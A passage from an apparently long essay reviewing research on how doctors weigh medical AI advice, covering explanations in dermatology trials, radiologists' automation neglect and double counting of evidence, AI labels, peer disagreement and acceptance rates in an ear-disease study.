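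The prediction that hidden reasons persuade more also depends on the kind of mistake readers make. Li and colleagues note that it reverses if readers never miss anything but sometimes see things that aren't there. A radiologist who had seen no mass would then know that there was none. The AI might be reacting to an imaginary mass, so its unexplained verdict would be less convincing to her. Real programs make both kinds of mistake, and when most of a program's marks are false, a doctor could reasonably be more suspicious of an unexplained alarm than of one she can check.

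So far the radiologist has looked at the image only once. In an appendix, Li and colleagues give an example in which hiding the reasons leads a doctor to look again. Reasons can settle some of the doubt that would make a second look worthwhile. In principle, the extra effort could make up for the information she loses when the reasons are hidden. But the example sets the AI's attention skill to zero, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

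The argument that reasons can't hurt also assumes that the doctor cares only about accuracy. Hidden reasons can protect a doctor's reputation, and this can change whether showing reasons is better than hiding them.

### Explanations when the AI is wrong

In most of the experiments that tested whether explanations protect people from wrong advice, explanations made people more likely to follow it. In the model, explanations do protect doctors. The radiologist accepts all 465 wrong recommendations among her 1,000 patients when she sees only the verdicts, but none when she also sees the reasons.

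In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 15 diagnostic decisions each. The students gave a judgement before and after seeing an AI's advice, which came with or without an explanation. The AI was right in 73% of cases. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

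*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) found a similar tendency among clinicians deciding which patients to refer for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The explanations listed the features behind the AI's recommendation or set out a score. Clinicians who saw them tended to rely more on incorrect recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation.

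The most detailed evidence concerns skin disease. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran one experiment with 623 people who had no medical training and another with 153 primary care physicians. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in August 2026. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of AI output:

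- the AI's prediction with a confidence level and nothing else
- the prediction with a heat map of the image regions that contributed to it
- the prediction with similar images that carried the same diagnosis
- the prediction with written reasons from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that could also process images.

The lay participants looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph once with the AI and once without it. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Its help raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but this average combines large gains and large losses. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

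| What came with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The order is the same in every column. The more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more harm it did when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if explanations simply made people more likely to follow the AI. The four kinds of output did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but when the AI was wrong, written reasons reduced accuracy significantly more than the bare prediction did.

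On these figures, whether written reasons help depends on how accurate the AI is. Compared with a bare prediction, they raise diagnostic accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lower it by 6.5 points when the AI is wrong. They therefore improve diagnostic accuracy on average if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, provided that the two effects stay the same size as the AI's accuracy changes. Most products would meet that threshold. However, an average that counts all mistakes equally may be the wrong measure, because mistaking a melanoma for a mole is much worse than the reverse.

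The quality of the written reasons did not seem to matter much. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right, the advantage of written reasons over heat maps and similar images was more noticeable among the low-rated explanations. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article about the study, that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

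In one photograph, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and the language model justified the mistake by writing that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but a benign mole can also be somewhat asymmetrical. According to Xu and colleagues, the written reasons rarely described signs that weren't there. More often they cited real diagnostic criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly.

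### What the physicians did

The physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, with no patient information, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. On the four diseases the study focused on, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI. The AI's help raised that by 21.5 percentage points.

The ranking of explanations was different for these physicians. The bare prediction raised their accuracy most, by about 26 points, and written reasons raised it least, by about 18. Zewe's report that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction" is true of the averages. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from written reasons being 21 points worse than the bare prediction to 4 points better, so the study does not establish that they are worse.

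Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians were resilient to wrong advice, because wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy with any of the four kinds of output. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the physicians were right only about one time in nine and had very little accuracy to lose, whereas the lay participants started at about 70%. A physician who swapped one wrong diagnosis for the AI's different wrong diagnosis would also count as unaffected, even though the AI had persuaded them.

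A better argument for resilience comes from the 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. More of the students than the physicians were right only when the AI was right, which suggests that medical experience helps people question the AI. But this difference between the groups doesn't show that physicians used the explanations to catch the AI's mistakes.

Written reasons did seem to help the physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without any AI. Physicians who know when they are likely to be wrong can order a test or ask a colleague, so this could be valuable even if it doesn't improve the first diagnosis.

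### How much to show

Several experiments have varied the amount of explanation an AI gives, and more explanation has generally not been better. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) compared four versions of an AI tool for diagnosing breast cancer, each with more explanation than the last. All four were better than no AI, but the most detailed version did notably worse than the simplest on every measure, including performance, trust and how understandable clinicians found it.

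A separate experiment by Li and others let doctors see an AI's diagnosis and then revise their own. Some doctors saw an explanation that listed 3 of the features the AI's model had used, and others saw 10 or 30. Explanations improved doctors' performance and made them less likely to overestimate the chance that a patient was ill, but doctors were more likely to follow the AI when they saw 3 features than when they saw 10 or 30.

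The paper reporting the experiment attributes this pattern to choice overload, in which people given too many items to consider stop using them well. The pattern could also mean that hidden reasons persuade more, since a doctor who sees 30 features has more opportunity to notice that the AI is relying on something she considers irrelevant, or that it has found nothing new. The longer list should improve doctors' decisions if they follow the AI less because they have found flaws in its reasoning, but not if the list has merely worn them out. In the breast cancer study, performance fell as well as trust, which fits overload better.

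### Do people follow an AI more when they can't see inside it?

Li and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that an uninterpretable AI can be more persuasive. One is a medical study by Clement and colleagues. The other, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022), took place at a large international fashion company. In a field experiment there, employees received recommendations either from a model whose workings they could see or from one whose workings they could not. According to MIT Sloan's summary, employees were more likely to accept advice from the model that was harder to question.

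In the theory, someone who can see the reasons for advice accepts less of it and makes better decisions, because she rejects the bad recommendations. In the fashion study, employees who used the interpretable model also accepted less advice, but they made worse decisions, apparently because they looked inside the model and overruled it when they should have followed it. They also weren't diagnosing anyone, and nothing in their work closely resembles a tumour that one reader has seen and another has missed.

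Medical studies, however, mostly find that explanations increase trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that supports its classification with text and marked regions of the image. Dermatologists trusted it significantly more than a conventional AI and were more confident in their own diagnoses when they used it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, found that explanations had a positive effect on trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it and on decision-making in 23 of 34. Only six studies measured effects on safety, of which two found a positive effect and two a negative one.

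Doctors can trust an AI more without following its recommendations more often. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Explanations made the clinicians more confident and made the AI seem more useful, but did not appear to change how often their decisions matched its recommendations.

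Many of these clinicians followed one part of a recommendation and adjusted or postponed another, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. The theory doesn't allow for this, because its doctor can only keep a diagnosis or replace it with the AI's. That simplification is reasonable for deciding whether a patient has cancer, but poor for choosing doses. It may not suit all diagnoses either, since a radiologist who is unsure about an AI's mark can ask for another scan in six months.

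### Explanations that don't explain the disagreement

These experiments are a poor test of the theory, mainly because their explanations didn't show people why they and the AI disagreed. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the AI, but not what the AI found there or how much that finding counted. Two readers can look at the same spot and draw different conclusions. Similar images give people something to compare, but they don't show which feature the AI relied on.

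The written reasons in the dermatology study are even further from what the theory assumes. A separate image model made the prediction, and the language model then wrote a justification for it, even when the prediction was wrong. A doctor who reads this text learns what could be said for the diagnosis, but may learn almost nothing about how the AI reached it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may also have made its tone more confident.

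In the model, by contrast, the AI truthfully shows what it found and how it weighed each finding, and the doctor draws the correct inference. So the harm that explanations did in the experiments with medical students and lay people doesn't refute the theory, but it does cast doubt on applying the theory to current products, because a product marketed as interpretable may only be giving users arguments for whatever it has concluded.

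The lay participants are a poor test of the theory for another reason. People who know little about skin cancer should have low comprehension skill, which would put them in the top row of the earlier table. The theory predicts that they will follow the AI with or without its reasons, so it doesn't explain why a fluent paragraph made them follow it more. The more likely explanation is psychological: a coherent story is easier to accept than a bare number, and people who read that a mole has an irregular border may start to see it that way.

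The experiments also report only how explanations changed accuracy or agreement on average, over all disagreements. According to the theory, showing the reasons should make the most skilled doctors more willing to follow the AI when it has found something they missed, and make doctors of middling skill less willing to follow it when it has only weighed the findings differently. These effects could cancel out in the average. So although explanations left the intensive care clinicians' agreement with the AI unchanged, they may have done nothing, or they may have changed many decisions in opposite directions.

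A proper test would record more about the initial diagnosis. Before seeing the AI's output, each doctor would mark every finding they had noticed and say which one they thought decisive. Half the doctors would then see only the AI's verdict, and the other half would also see its actual findings and their weights. The researchers could sort the disagreements by cause and check whether the reasons had opposite effects on the two kinds. They would also need cases where the doctor and the AI agreed on a wrong diagnosis, to see whether the AI's findings helped doctors notice the mistake.

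The same information would be useful in a product. Xu and colleagues suggest that software should give clinicians a short rationale in routine cases and show more evidence, such as similar cases or features that conflict with one another, when the clinician's initial diagnosis differs from the AI's. More specifically, the theory suggests that software should first show any AI finding missing from the doctor's own list. Systems that check finished chest X-ray reports for overlooked findings already do something similar. A doctor who gets such an alert still has to judge whether the finding is real, but no longer has to guess whether the AI has found something new.

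## How much weight doctors give the AI against their own reading

Li and colleagues assume that doctors know how reliable they and the AI are, and that they combine the two opinions by Bayes' rule, but real doctors combine them badly. The most thorough test so far, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. They moved their readings towards its predictions, but on average those readings got no better.

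### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and with both.

The AI, a 2019 program called CheXpert, gave a probability for each of several abnormalities but no reasons. It used only the image, while a radiologist could also know the patient's history. The history can help explain a cloudy patch on the lung, which could be pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pus from pneumonia, while cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

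Before starting, the radiologists read how the AI's accuracy compared with that of other radiologists, looked at 50 sample X-rays with its predictions, and had to correctly answer questions about the experiment. For each patient, they then used a slider to estimate the probability of each abnormality and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy patches in the lungs (airspace opacity), and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

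Most of the radiologists (159) each read 60 patients once, 15 in each condition. Another 33, all staff of a Vietnamese healthcare system, read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier predictions. The last 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it, which is the closest of the three designs to an initial diagnosis followed by a final one. Readings from the second and third groups show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes when she sees the AI's prediction.

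Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, and doctors mainly test patients they already suspect of having an abnormality. Agarwal and colleagues therefore set the correct answers by asking five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York to read all 324 cases. They counted an abnormality as present if the radiologists' average probability exceeded 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with those five specialists.

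By that standard the AI scored 0.85, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and beat 78% of the radiologists. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues instead use the average opinion of the other participants as the truth, and the AI then beats only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. The AI was therefore clearly better than a typical participant or about as good, depending on the standard. The findings on how the AI's help affected the radiologists hold under both standards.

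### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their average distance from the specialists' verdict did not shrink significantly, and they took 4% longer. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their distance from the verdict by 4%.

A reader who optimally combined each radiologist's unaided opinion with the AI's prediction would have scored 0.88, higher than the AI alone and higher than 86% of the radiologists.

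Seeing the AI's predictions had little effect on the radiologists' average accuracy because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI put the chance of an abnormality below 20%, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. Similarly, they improved accuracy when radiologists were unsure and reduced it when radiologists were confident that nothing was wrong. The AI rarely gave a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the AI is confident that there is an abnormality.

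These losses rule out perfect Bayesian updating, because a perfect reasoner never does worse on average for seeing the AI's prediction.

### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a modified version of Bayes' rule to their answers. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, which makes it possible to attach a weight to each source:

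$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = b\cdot\log\frac{P(A\mid Y=1,H)}{P(A\mid Y=0,H)} + d\cdot\log(\text{odds without AI})$$

Here $Y=1$ means the abnormality is present and $Y=0$ means it is absent. $A$ is the AI's prediction, and $H$ is what the radiologist knows without the AI. The fraction is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction for someone who already knows $H$. A perfect Bayesian has $b = d = 1$.

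*Automation neglect* means that $b$ is smaller than $d$, so the radiologist gives the AI's information too little weight relative to her own. *Automation bias* means that $b$ is larger than $d$. *Signal dependence neglect* means that the radiologist wrongly leaves $H$ out of the fraction and uses $P(A\mid Y=1)/P(A\mid Y=0)$, as if the AI's prediction were unrelated to the features she has already seen on the same X-ray.

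Suppose a patient's chance of disease is 10% before anyone looks at the X-ray, or odds of 1 to 9. What the radiologist sees multiplies the odds by 4, giving 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI's prediction alone would multiply the original odds by 6, but it already reflects everything she saw, plus a little more. The correct odds are therefore 6 to 9, or 40%, so the prediction should multiply her odds by only 6/4, or 1.5. If she treats it as independent of her own reading, she multiplies by the full 6 and arrives at 24 to 9, or 73%.

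Automation neglect alone would do her no harm here. Suppose she understands the overlap but gives the AI a weight of 0.26. The factor of 1.5 shrinks to $1.5^{0.26}$, about 1.11, and she ends up at 33.1% instead of the correct 40%. The median radiologist in the experiment behaved as if a false alarm were half as bad as a miss, which means following up whenever the chance of disease is above one in three. So she narrowly decides against following up a patient she should follow up, but she would have made the same decision without the AI.

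Agarwal and colleagues prove a general result about radiologists who give their own evidence full weight ($d = 1$) and the AI's too little. The AI moves such a radiologist's estimate in the right direction without overshooting, so any resulting change in her decision is an improvement. With automation bias, she can overreact to the AI and act when the evidence doesn't justify it.

Signal dependence neglect is worse because it can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI's prediction, taken alone, multiplies the original odds by only 2, and again already includes what she saw. The AI has detected the same suspicious patch but also something reassuring, so the correct odds are 2 to 9, or 18%, and she should become less worried. But 18% is still higher than the 10% she started from, so she treats the prediction as mild support for disease, multiplies her odds of 4 to 9 by 2,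 and arrives at 47%.

Giving the AI little weight doesn't fix this. With a weight of 0.26, the factor of 2 becomes 1.2, and her estimate still rises from 31% to 35%. That is just over one in three, so she orders a follow-up that she would not have ordered without the AI, even though the same prediction, properly understood, is evidence against ordering it.

The radiologists appear to have made both mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the equation, using 11,420 readings by radiologists who assessed the same patient with and without the AI.

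| What the radiologist does about overlapping evidence | AI's weight, $b$ | Own weight, $d$ | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allows for it, one abnormality at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allows for it across all abnormalities | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fits far better than the others. Automation neglect appears in every row, so that finding holds whichever version is right. With a weight of 0.26, a prediction that should multiply the odds by 6 multiplies them by about 1.6.

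The two mistakes can offset each other. In the 40% example, a radiologist who uses the weights from the top row ends up at 44%, much closer to the truth than the 73% she would reach by counting the shared evidence twice at full weight. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could make their estimates less accurate, unless they also learn to discount the evidence they have already seen.

Wrong-way updating also explains the harm from uncertain predictions. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas a perfect Bayesian would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by the predicted effect of ignoring the overlap. In 25% of readings, radiologists were predicted to move the right way without going too far, and the AI reduced their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 0.095, compared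 with an overall average distance of 0.22. In 22%, they were predicted to move the wrong way, and the distance grew by 0.042. In the remaining 52%, they were predicted to move the right way but might overshoot, and the distance grew by 0.032. Weighted by each group's share of readings, these changes add up to almost zero.

The argument has two weak points. First, to work out what the AI's prediction adds to a radiologist's knowledge, Agarwal and colleagues had to infer that knowledge from the probabilities she reported without the AI. Two radiologists can both say 20%, one because she saw a faint patch and the other because she saw nothing but is generally cautious, and the same AI prediction should affect their estimates differently. Second, the proof that automation neglect is harmless requires $d$ to be exactly 1. At 0.88, a radiologist's estimate drifts towards even odds whenever she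 consults the AI, whatever it predicts, and with a rare disease that drift can itself cause false alarms. The drift is small, though, and the versions of the equation without signal dependence neglect do not reproduce the harm from uncertain predictions.

CheXpert gave no reasons, which probably made double counting hard to avoid. A radiologist who has noticed a cloudy patch and then reads "40%" can't tell whether the number reflects that patch or something else. In Li and colleagues' terms, she treats the AI's prediction as if it always came from an attention difference. A list of the AI's findings would at least let her cross off those she had already counted, but the experiment didn't test this.

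### Which cases to give to whom

If radiologists misuse the AI's predictions, a hospital might do better to decide who reads each X-ray and whether that reader sees the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues work out the best policy for airspace opacity. Once the AI has made its prediction, the case can go to the AI alone, to a radiologist who sees the prediction, or to a radiologist who doesn't. They weigh the cost of wrong decisions against the cost of reading, which is $10 per patient for a radiologist and nothing for the AI.

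Whether the AI or a radiologist should decide a case depends on how bad it is to miss an abnormality. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. As the cost rises, radiologists should take more of the cases, up to 51%, and read most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with sending every patient to an unassisted radiologist, the policy that minimises wrong decisions also saves $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

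A radiologist with the AI is the best choice in only a few cases. When the AI is nearly certain that nothing is wrong, its prediction helps radiologists, but they give it too little weight, so the AI alone does better still. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better than it does, and showing them its prediction makes them worse. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, even if a miss cost $10,000, but a radiologist who could see its prediction would decide most of the others.

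Agarwal and colleagues describe radiologists and AI as substitutes on individual cases, meaning that one does the work instead of the other. They did not test the separate claim that a better AI reduces the value of having a better radiologist.

I would be wrong to read the exact shares as a guide for hospitals.

The shares of cases assigned to the AI and to radiologists are based on a 2019 algorithm and consider one abnormality at a time. A more accurate AI would handle more of the cases. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew that the easy cases had already gone to the AI. The finding more likely to last is that showing a doctor the AI's prediction has drawbacks, and that a hospital may have reason to withhold the prediction when it is uncertain.

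### Weight that changes with confidence

A single pair of weights may be too simple to describe how people use advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the unknown process that links the truth to the AI's advice), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied 377 American residents who were not doctors. In each of 160 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI then told them "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates, each with one from before the advice and one from after.

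On average, participants moved their estimates 7 percentage points towards the AI's recommendation. They moved furthest when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when the AI confirmed their view. For example, people who already put the probability of "over 21" above about 62% tended not to change their estimate after the AI recommended "over 21".

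The modified Bayes' rule instead predicts that people who are nearly certain should move least, because a recommendation that doubles the odds moves someone from 50% to 67%, but only from 5% to 9.5%. A rule that Kovach and colleagues call weighted inertial updating fits better. Under this rule, a person moves part of the way from her own belief to the closest one that agrees with the recommendation. Suppose she moves a fifth of the way. If the AI's recommendation is "more likely over 21", the closest belief that agrees is 50%, so she moves from 5% to 14%, or from 40% to 42%. If she was already at 70%, she doesn't move.

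If doctors behave like this, an AI's mark on a mammogram could sway a hesitant radiologist less than one who is nearly certain that the mammogram is clear. That would fit the harm that CheXpert did to radiologists who were confident that nothing was wrong. Doctors would also gain little confidence when the AI agrees with them. That is reasonable if the AI has only the information they had, but it wastes any independent evidence the AI has.

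The comparison is limited because CheXpert gave the radiologists probabilities, while participants in the face experiment got only a verdict. About half of those participants also learnt how the AI was trained and how often it was right. The same patterns appeared with and without this information, so telling doctors how accurate an AI is may not be enough to make them weigh its advice properly.

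To weigh the AI well, a doctor has to examine both her own reasoning and the AI's advice. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2021) call the first self-monitoring and the second system monitoring. They studied how 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians did both when an AI gave them advice that could be wrong. Physicians who did these poorly tended to base decisions on their beliefs about themselves or the AI instead of the patient's data, or to check the advice only superficially. Wrong advice then left them less accurate than no advice.

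On this view, $b$ and $d$ are averages over many judgements about whom to believe. A radiologist who gives the AI an average weight of 0.26 may be accepting some predictions entirely and ignoring most of the others. Agarwal and colleagues also report that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gain more from the AI's help, which supports the importance of self-monitoring.

### Does the word "AI" lower the weight?

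Doctors might neglect an AI's advice simply because it comes from an AI. To test this, researchers can give doctors identical advice and change only its stated source.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) studied 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays, with written advice that was wrong for two of them. Human experts produced all the advice, but some doctors were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

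The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI. This gap was about half as large as the gap between their ratings of right and wrong advice. The other doctors showed no significant preference. Labelling the advice as AI did not significantly change how often either group made the correct diagnosis.

Discounting advice makes a doctor less accurate when the advice is right and more accurate when it is wrong, so the difference between those two accuracies measures weight better than overall accuracy does. If the label made doctors discount advice, that difference should be smaller. Gaube and colleagues found no significant sign of this either, but with only two wrong pieces of advice per doctor, they could easily have missed a modest effect. The doctors also saw the advice before committing to a diagnosis, so the experiment can't show whether the label affects persuasion.

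The radiologists' lower ratings of AI-labelled advice may not reflect a stable attitude. In the 2023 experiment that added marks to some of the X-rays, Gaube and colleagues again varied the stated source of the advice, and this time the doctors rated it higher when it was labelled as coming from an AI.

A randomised study from October 2026 comes closer to everyday practice. It tested how internal medicine faculty responded to consultation advice, the kind of answer a doctor gets after referring a question to a specialist. According to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), they rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from. Adoption is a better measure than a rating, since what the radiologists in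 the 2021 experiment said about the AI didn't match what they did.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists compared psychological advice from an AI and an expert without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI's advice, yet 93.55% preferred the advice they believed came from an expert. That figure may not reflect greater trust in experts, because the study did not assign those beliefs at random. The clinicians could not tell the two sources apart, and they may have guessed "expert" for whichever answer they liked better.

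Members of the public seem to rate advice lower when it carries an AI label. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) found that its 2,280 participants were biased against medical advice they thought involved AI, even when a physician had supposedly supervised it. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied both the label and the true source. The AI label lowered the average trust score from 3.80 to 3.67. Text written by a language model scored 3.85, against 3.62 for text written by people, so the content affected trust more than the label did.

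For doctors, then, the label probably explains little of the automation neglect in the chest X-ray experiment. A simpler explanation, which Gaube and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper, is that people discount anyone's advice relative to their own judgement. Nobody seems to have measured the weights $b$ and $d$ in the same way for a human colleague's opinion. If radiologists also gave a colleague's probability a weight of about 0.26, the name "automation neglect" would be misleading.

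### Deferring to an equally reliable adviser

How much weight doctors should give an AI's opinion is related to a question philosophers ask about disagreement between people. Suppose you disagree with an epistemic peer, someone who has the same evidence as you and is equally good at judging it. How far should you move towards their conclusion?

In an example from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends who have always been equally good at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. On the equal weight view, each should now think the other's answer is about as likely to be right as their own. On the steadfast view, the friend who did the sum correctly may stick to their answer because their reasoning was sound. A doctor may not be able to tell her sound reasoning from her unsound reasoning, because both can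 feel the same to her, so the equal weight view is the safer policy when she has no other way to check.

When a doctor and an AI disagree and their opinions deserve equal weight, the patient's chance of disease is what it was before either gave an opinion, not 50%. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each classify 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy correctly, and make their mistakes independently. If only one of them finds cancer, that opinion multiplies the odds of cancer by 9 and the other divides them by 9. In the screening example, the chance of cancer would therefore still be 0.5%, and a radiologist who split the difference and called it 50% would overestimate it a hundredfold.

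How far the radiologist should move toward the AI's opinion also depends on why they disagree. If the difference is one of attention, they don't have the same evidence, so they aren't peers on this case, however similar their track records. She should look at what the AI found and, if it is really there, usually defer to the AI. A comprehension difference is closer to what the philosophers have in mind, and she then has little to go on except how good each of them is at interpretation. If the AI's opinion already reflects all of her evidence, correctly weighed, she should adopt it outright, as in the 40% example, even if she is just as good as the AI at reading the evidence she had.

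Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, doubt that an AI can be a doctor's peer. Peerhood is hard to establish even between people, and notions such as intelligence and freedom from bias don't transfer easily to a program. This is a fair objection to borrowing the philosophers' vocabulary, but calculating how much weight to give an AI's verdict doesn't depend on the concept of a peer. The doctor needs to know the AI's error rates for patients like hers and how far its evidence overlaps with her own, though in practice she often knows neither.

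Pozzi and colleagues test three common policies against an imaginary case. A 75-year-old patient with kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut arrives at an emergency department with a small blood clot in the lung. An AI that performs about as well as human clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The experienced doctor in charge, Dr Parker, would rather give none and monitor the patient closely. The clot could be dangerous, but blood thinners could cause dangerous bleeding, and clinical guidelines don't settle which risk is worse.

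The first policy is to defer to the AI. Grote and Berens defended a version of this in 2020 for cases where a dermatologist and an algorithm disagree with similar confidence. They argued that the algorithm has probably learnt from several experts' opinions. That is a good reason to give it more weight than one colleague's opinion, provided the patient resembles those it learnt from. Dr Parker's patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is worried about bleeding, which the AI may be unable to take into account. Pozzi and colleagues add that a doctor must be able to explain a treatment to the patient, and "the AI recommended it" is a poor explanation.

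Letting the doctor overrule the AI, as ethical and legal guidelines often require, protects that responsibility. But she still has to decide when to overrule it. If doctors already give AI too little weight, a habit of overruling it whenever they can't verify its output would lead them to reject correct advice as well as wrong advice.

Kempt and Nagel propose asking another physician whenever the doctor and the AI disagree. German breast screening has a similar step: when a radiologist accepts an alert, several radiologists discuss the case. A second doctor is most useful if she brings evidence or judgement that the first one lacked. If she reads the same image and has the same blind spots, her agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and treating it as independent would repeat the double-counting mistake with a human in place of the AI. Kempt and Nagel's rule also doesn't help when the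 doctor and the AI agree on a wrong diagnosis.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that doctors should first ask what a disagreement is about, and that some disagreements don't need to be settled in favour of either side. Dr Parker and the AI may agree on every fact about the clot and still recommend different treatments, because they differ on how to weigh a small risk of death from the clot against a larger risk of bleeding. Greater accuracy on either side wouldn't resolve that difference, and the patient is best placed to decide.

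## Which doctors are persuaded, and how often rightly

Most diagnoses have a single right answer, though Dr Parker's dilemma may not. When there is one, a researcher can check whether doctors who revised their diagnosis on an AI's advice were right to do so. For each patient, the researcher needs to know the doctor's initial and final diagnoses, the AI's recommendation and the correct diagnosis.

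Two rates are more useful than a simple count of changed diagnoses: how often a doctor accepts conflicting advice when the AI is right, and how often when it is wrong. The count combines corrected errors with right answers changed to wrong ones, and it doesn't show whether doctors who rejected the advice avoided a mistake or turned down help. A doctor who accepts 80% of conflicting advice whether the AI is right or wrong is trusting but can't tell good advice from bad.

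### Thirteen doctors and a hundred ears

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) published unusually full counts in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Three professors of otology (ear medicine), five senior residents and five junior residents sorted 100 photographs of eardrums into three groups: a long-standing infection with a hole in the eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they read the same photographs in a new order, with an AI's verdict on each. The AI gave no reasons or confidence level. It classified 95 of the 100 correctly.

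In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the doctor's initial diagnosis differed from the AI's. The doctors accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these (79%), and 379 of those acceptances were right. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33. Over all 1,300 readings, the doctors corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 90%.

Using the AI can't have caused most of the 46 spoiled answers. In 33 of them, the AI had agreed with the doctor's correct initial diagnosis, but the doctor gave a wrong one three months later. Yi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary variation between readings. They also suggest that the AI misled the professors, who, with its help, wrongly diagnosed fluid more often than the residents did. But their own counts give this little support, because the professors spoiled 15 right answers and accepted only two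 wrong recommendations, so at least 13 of the 15 had some other cause.

The same variation must have produced some of the 384 corrections, since a doctor may get a photograph right on a second reading without any help. No group read the photographs twice without the AI, so nobody can tell how many. But a rise of 26 percentage points is surely too large to be mostly luck or practice.

Because the AI was wrong about five photographs, the published counts also limit the possible values for how often each group accepted right and wrong advice. The table shows these ranges.

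| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the AI | 79% | 65% | 54% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 90% | 94% | 87% |
| Accepted conflicting advice | 66% | 84% | 80% |
| Accepted it when the AI was right | 77–79% | 90–94% | 82–85% |
| Accepted it when the AI was wrong | 13–14% | 20–26% | 36–53% |
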